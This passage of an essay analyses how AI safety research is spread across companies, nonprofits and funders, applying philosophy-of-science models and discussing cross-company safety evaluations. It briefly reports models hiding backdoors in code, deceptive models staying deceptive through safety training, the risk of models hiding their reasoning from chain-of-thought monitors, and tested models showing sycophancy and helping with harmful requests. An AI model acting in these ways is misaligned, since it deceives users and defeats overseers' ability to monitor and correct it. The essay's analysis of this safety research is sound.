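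Control is more directly connected to someone who left. Redwood Research, which Buck Shlegeris co-founded after his time at MIRI, developed much of the early work on it. One of the group's protocols is designed to stop a capable model that might be misaligned from hiding backdoors in the code it writes. Redwood is a small organization, and Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three large companies up to July 2024. Shlegeris's reasons for leaving MIRI are unclear, though, and he might have developed the same ideas without any disagreement there.

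Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic, a company that could use real models to test the concerns he had studied. In 2024 he led a study there in which models trained to be deceptive generally remained deceptive after safety training. Delaney and colleagues use it as an example of research on model organisms, one of the subjects they thought companies had little incentive to pursue. His move made Anthropic's research more varied, though a departure can also make research at the organization left behind more uniform, which is the usual worry about exit.

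Researchers who leave an organization also influence newcomers in ways that a count of affiliations cannot measure. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Anthropic had at least one author on 51 papers and OpenAI on 74, but outsiders led many of those. An experienced researcher who changes employers can take a research agenda to new students as well as new colleagues. Students who adopt their mentor's agenda increase the amount of research but don't add another approach.

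### One large funder

Leaving changes little if the main funders share the views of the managers who rejected an agenda. The field can then have dozens of independent organizations but much less variety in their research than their number suggests.

The acknowledgments in the conference papers suggest that philanthropic money is highly concentrated. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, in 120 papers. They credited the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Counting only these three, the effective number of funders, calculated like N for approaches, is about 1.3.

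That figure overstates a single funder's power over the whole field. The 120 papers are only about 5 percent of all safety papers at these conferences, but about a fifth of the roughly 600 with a tie to a safety organization or funder. Open Philanthropy therefore matters most to people who work on AI safety full time outside the large companies, who are also the most likely to need a grant after leaving an employer. But acknowledgments may understate its influence, because a grant can fund a training program or an institute whose researchers never mention the funder.

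A single funder could in principle produce more variety than several. Suppose one foundation divides its money equally among four agendas, while four other foundations each give everything to interpretability. The single foundation supports an N of 4, and the other four together support an N of 1. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that funders should find out what companies are likely to do anyway and consider funding different work, so that the field as a whole is diversified.

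Open Philanthropy may fund a varied portfolio, but its total of 120 credits doesn't show whether they are spread across every approach or concentrated in two or three. Even if the portfolio is varied, one set of people would still be deciding which rival agendas are respectable enough to support. Open Philanthropy also influences how people divide up the field, because Delaney and colleagues drew on its description of the subject, among several others, to build their categories.

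Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also paid for AFFINE's small grant for agent foundations in 2025. Few people in the field would choose those two recipients to advance a single agenda, so the grant shows that a donor can support rival approaches, though its size shows how unequal that support can be. If a funder gives 99 percent of the money to one agenda and 1 percent to another, N is only 1.02.

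The Future of Life Institute reports that in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute had created. This gives researchers outside the company another possible source of money. The amount doesn't show whether the money will support approaches OpenAI would not pursue itself or more of the kind it already favors.

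Governments can also fund approaches that neither companies nor the main philanthropists favor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a program on AI systems with mathematical guarantees that their risk stays below a set level. Delaney and colleagues classed this as safety by design, which companies have little reason to fund. Strauss and colleagues received funding for their research on everyday harms from the Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

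Agent foundations is an unfashionable approach that has no such backer. The former MIRI researchers needed much less money than a laboratory that trains models, but they have received little. AFFINE's organizers blame funders' impatience. They have an obvious interest in that explanation, and a skeptical funder might simply think the research is unlikely to work. Having more funders would not help the researchers if they all shared that view.

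## Whether dividing research among rival organizations produces more knowledge

Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that variety in a field often makes it more likely that somebody will find an approach that works, even when every researcher agrees on which approach is best.

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Each chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all choose it, and "they are still working on the problem." The group may do better if some of them build models instead, because the tenth person to take up a method usually adds much less than the first.

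### When splitting the effort helps

Take ten researchers who can each work on approach A or approach B. With n people working on it, each approach succeeds with probability

A: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Approach A has at most an 80 percent chance of success and approach B at most 50 percent, and each added person closes half of the remaining gap to that limit. Someone working alone would have a 40 percent chance with A and a 25 percent chance with B, so people who ignore what the others are doing all pick A. With all ten people on it, A succeeds 79.9 percent of the time, but the tenth person adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

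If three of them move to B, A's chance of success falls only to 79.4 percent, while B's rises from zero to 43.8 percent. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently and either one would be enough, the probability that both fail is 0.206 × 0.563, or 0.116, so the group has an 88.4 percent chance of success. Putting six people on A and four on B would make that chance very slightly higher, and even with only one person on B it would be 84.9 percent.

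The gain disappears if B fails whenever A does. The three researchers on B then add nothing, and the group succeeds 79.4 percent of the time, slightly less often than if everyone had worked on A. To keep his algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that his two methods could never both succeed. That can't be true of A and B, because their limits, 0.8 and 0.5, add up to more than 1. If the limits were 0.6 and 0.3 and the methods never both succeeded, an even split would give a 87 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if all ten people worked on the better method.

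Agendas that share an assumption are more likely to fail together. Interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring both look for signs of trouble in a large trained network, so a model that hid its intentions well enough might defeat both. Agent foundations depends much less on today's networks, so if it failed, it would probably be for other reasons. That makes it worth some effort even to people who doubt it. If its limit were only 10 percent, moving one of the ten researchers from A to agent foundations would still raise the group's chance of success from 79.9 to 80.9 percent.

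These figures assume that the first person on an approach achieves the most. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join and then levels off. The chance of success is then

limit × (3s² − 2s³)

where s is the number of people working on the method as a share of the number it needs to reach its limit. If A and B each need all ten researchers, seven people on A have a 62.7 percent chance and three on B have 10.8 percent. Together they succeed 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if everyone works on A. One person alone on B would have a 1.4 percent chance.

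Experiments on the largest models probably need a critical mass of people and chips, whereas mathematics needs much less. Kitcher pointed out that when research needs a critical mass, one person who switches methods alone achieves little, but the head of a laboratory can help by switching and taking the whole group along. Anthropic's founders avoided this problem because they left OpenAI together and had backing from investors.

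Time pressure also weakens the case for splitting up. To illustrate with Kitcher's model of two incompatible theories, suppose one theory has a 55 percent chance of being true and its rival 45 percent. If putting everyone on the true theory is worth 1 and putting everyone on the false one is worth −1, putting everyone on the likelier theory has an expected value of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1. If dividing the group gives a 60 percent chance of finding out which theory is true, and finding out is worth 0.5, dividing has an expected value of 0.3. But if delay reduces the value of finding out to less than about 0.17, the group should put everyone on the likelier theory. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a reason to concentrate research that people with longer forecasts lack.

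Kitcher thought ambition could lead people to work on a neglected method. If a successful method brings a prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win, each person on a crowded method has only a small chance. For example, with six people on method A and four on method B, each person on A has a 13.1 percent chance of a prize and each person on B has an 11.7 percent chance. Nobody could improve their chance by switching, and this split is also the best one for the group. AI safety has no such prize, because nobody can yet tell which approach has succeeded, so researchers who choose a neglected agenda need a funder to reward them in advance.

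### Whether one success is enough

The 88 percent figure assumes that one working approach is enough, and Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognize a correct answer once somebody had it. Both assumptions may fail for rival AI companies. Suppose A and B are two companies' safety methods, each company uses only its own, and an unsafe model from either could cause a catastrophe. Both methods then have to work, which has a probability of 0.794 × 0.438, or about 35 percent. If a company whose method fails finds out in time and adopts the other's, the figure returns to 88 percent.

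Dividing safety research among companies that build frontier models is much more valuable if they learn from each other. Learning from other organizations matters less for a nonprofit or a university group, which can fail at its research without releasing a dangerous model.

### How much separated groups should tell each other

Sharing every result immediately can also lead most researchers to abandon a correct idea because of one mistaken study. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) illustrates this with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well, but the study was careful and researchers reasonably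 believed it, so for about two decades hardly anyone did the work that would have exposed the mistake. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually established that the bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they do not know. In his simulations, the true rates were 0.5 and 0.499. In each round, every scientist tries the method they think is better 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. If an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to drop the better method, nobody collects new evidence about it, and the group may never return to it.

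Zollman compared a group in which everyone sees all the results with a ring in which each person sees only two neighbors' results. The ring was more likely to settle on the better method. A misleading result reached only a few people at a time, so others went on using the better method long enough to show its value.

Stubbornness had a similar effect. Scientists who started with very firm beliefs did not abandon a method after one bad run, and they did better when they shared everything. But when scientists with firm beliefs saw few results, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that variety is useful only while a group is still finding out which option is better.

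If an AI laboratory is made up of like-minded people with strong convictions and doesn't share its results, it risks keeping a disagreement alive long after the evidence should have ended it.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of conditions. The ring's advantage was noticeable only when there were few researchers, each researcher collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. With ten researchers doing 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was under two percentage points when one method succeeded 50 percent of the time and the other 51 percent, and it disappeared when the better method's success rate was 52.5 percent.

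Outside those conditions, limiting communication mostly wasted time. With 100 researchers and success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, and the ring found it in every run. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Parts of AI safety may meet the narrow conditions under which the ring has an advantage. Some agendas have only a handful of researchers, and evidence about far more capable systems is scarce. But this doesn't establish that the ring would do better there, because the model also assumes that each trial clearly succeeds or fails. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell which of these models fits a given real community. They also cite a model in which better-connected groups do better when some participants are biased and try to persuade the others. Companies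 with products to defend have a lot in common with those biased participants.

Unlike the ulcer researchers, who had a fixed question, AI safety researchers study systems that change every few months. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, an economics working paper, finds that when the best choice changes quickly enough, groups with only fast connections do little better in the long run than people choosing at random. The best arrangement is a large, closely connected core and several small communities that make different choices and exchange information with the core slowly. Small independent groups that publish their work would fit that description better than two large companies that recruit from each other and follow each other's releases closely.

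### What rival companies have shared

AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications and from people who change jobs. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a significant part of the research on testing models for misalignment happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. They think this lets blind spots develop.

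In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, using the same kind of access that software developers buy. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results on the same day in August.

Anthropic compared four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For much of the work it used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that made up unusual situations and played the user in long conversations meant to draw out bad behavior. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, with the tested model's identity hidden in nearly all cases.

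Anthropic found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and in extreme cases models came to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional.

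OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented facts more often.

Neither company claimed its comparison was precise. Anthropic's software gave OpenAI's models an unfamiliar way of using tools, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out any test that required a model's private reasoning. These limits somewhat support Anthropic's 2023 argument that access through another company's product is not enough for safety research, although the access was good enough to find serious faults.

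OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It also valued the more unusual tests, such as those for whistleblowing, because they went beyond the areas it prioritized. The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it revealed new ones, though a company may be reluctant to admit that a competitor found something it had missed. The exercise also compared finished models rather than research agendas.

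Individual researchers from different companies have also worked together. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues jointly argued for chain-of-thought monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Current models can sustain long reasoning only by writing down intermediate steps, much as a person uses paper for a long calculation. If the most dangerous actions need that much reasoning, some of it should appear in text that a monitor can check.

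The 41 authors called this opportunity fragile because training might teach models to hide their reasoning, and future models might reason in internal numbers that people can't read. They asked developers to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as people who had left such companies or never worked at one. Evan Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo were among them, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman endorsed the paper. People separated by earlier departures could evidently still agree on a technical recommendation. But they wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind any company.

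Such broad agreement could also narrow the range of research. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to leave models' written reasoning alone might rule out better safety methods, including some that train the reasoning directly. Process-oriented learning, one of the six research directions Anthropic listed in 2023, is close to such a method. If every company adopted the same rule at once and it was a mistake, it might take a long time for anyone to find out, as happened with ulcers.

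The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was also an author. Other researchers may now be less willing to discuss unpublished safety work with people at rival companies.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Rai (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the companies had not completed a deal and that the details might change.

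A binding agreement could make access more dependable, because a company that can cut off a rival for commercial reasons can also end the rival's safety tests. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their 2025 results, Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for violating its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, the three companies have also been discussing common safety standards since July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed people who said the companies hoped to launch a body of their own, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

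Such cooperation has legal and competitive problems. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers warned coordination among the leading laboratories could count as restricting output, which American antitrust law forbids. Dario Amodei suggested an exemption for safety work, but OpenAI's policy chief thought it unnecessary. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leaders could use safety rules to protect their position. He competes with them, but his concern is reasonable and also applies to research. If three companies define what counts as adequate safety evidence, approaches that produce other kinds of evidence may struggle to gain acceptance.

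### What rivalry costs

Separate organizations repeat each other's work. Some repetition is useful because a second group may catch the first group's mistakes, but both gain little by spending months building the same test software. In the original example of ten researchers, if the groups of seven and three each lost two people's effort to rebuilding tools, their joint chance would fall from 88 to 83 percent, which is still better than putting everyone on A. Where a method needs a critical mass of researchers, the same losses would make a bad split worse.

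Companies can reduce duplication by releasing their tools. Anthropic has published several of its tests, and Bowman and colleagues expect publishing them to help other developers more than joint exercises, which take a lot of organizing. They expect closely coordinated testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety evaluations.

Zollman's results support secrecy less than they may appear to. Information travels slowly around his ring network, but every result, including the failures, reaches someone else. A company may never publish a failed experiment, so its rivals can spend a year repeating it. MIRI's secret research had the same drawback, although MIRI was acting out of caution rather than commercial interest.

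The most serious drawback arises when a spin-off builds frontier models itself. Kitcher's model compares ways of dividing people over the same period of time, but competition can shorten that period by pushing companies to release more capable models sooner. If this cut the ten researchers' overall chance of success by a tenth, it would fall from 88 percent to just under 80, eliminating the benefit of dividing them. Amodei himself asked AI companies in September 2026 to improve their most advanced models more slowly. Lingering bad feeling from the split between Anthropic and OpenAI is unlikely to make such a slowdown easier to arrange.

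Anthropic's defenders reply that a safety laboratory needs frontier models to study, and that rivals can copy what it does well. The first argument is convincing for research that involves training models or looking inside them, but less so for tests of behavior, because most of the testing in the 2025 exercise used ordinary commercial access.

There is also some evidence that rivals copy each other's safety practices. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, Sam Altman publicly called it "a great idea" and promised to do the same. The response was quick, but it was only a promise, and the practice is easy to describe and takes relatively few resources. A rival would find it much harder to copy a safety method that made its models slower or less useful. Rivals can copy commercial successes as easily as they can copy evaluator access,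 and those successes speed up the race.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's founding accelerated the development of AI. OpenAI already had a powerful competitor in Google, so one more rival probably made less difference than the first. The founders also took a risk on behalf of people outside both companies, who had no say in whether the extra research was worth the extra competition.

### Protecting a minority approach inside one organization

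A single organization could also assign seven people to A and three to B and have the same 88 percent chance without creating a competitor. The smaller team would keep its access to models, and its colleagues would learn about its failures as well as its successes.

Separating researchers is only one way to keep several ideas under study. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes others, including people's reluctance to change their habits and errors in what they tell each other. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend including stubborn or curious researchers who keep studying an option when it looks less promising, and requiring more data before a group accepts or rejects a theory. Either would work inside one laboratory where everyone shares all their results.

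During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory worked on two designs for a plutonium bomb. Most of the early work went into a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, while a small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives. In 1944, measurements showed that the gun would not work with plutonium made in reactors, and the laboratory reorganized around implosion. It could do so quickly partly because some of its staff had been working on implosion for more than a year.

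Los Alamos had wartime funding and a measurement that settled the question. An AI company's leaders must keep funding a minority approach without knowing whether they will ever get such a measurement. The history of these organizations is discouraging, because teams have depended on leaders who could change their minds about supporting them. OpenAI's managers reportedly refused the Superalignment team computing power that the company had promised it, and MIRI's leaders closed the Agent Foundations team after losing faith in its work.

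A protected budget would need firmer rules than OpenAI's had. The company could specify the amount for each year and put someone outside the product side in charge of it. It could also let the team publish without the approval of managers who favor another approach. An outside body could hold the money or the computing power, although that would make the team somewhat like a separate organization. A determined board could still abolish these protections, but they would make breaking the promise more visible and embarrassing.

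Internal teams can also lack conviction. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from working on it, and a manager can assign people to an approach they think is second best. They may do the work competently but give up at the first serious difficulty. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. People who care enough about an agenda to leave a well-paid job for it are more likely to persist like this, for better or worse.

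When a research agenda is expensive, a protected team inside the existing organization has a large advantage over leaving, because the alternative may be another company racing to build frontier models. Leaving does much less harm when the agenda is cheap, as with agent foundations, because a few mathematicians with their own grant do not speed up anyone's product releases and can publish whatever they find.
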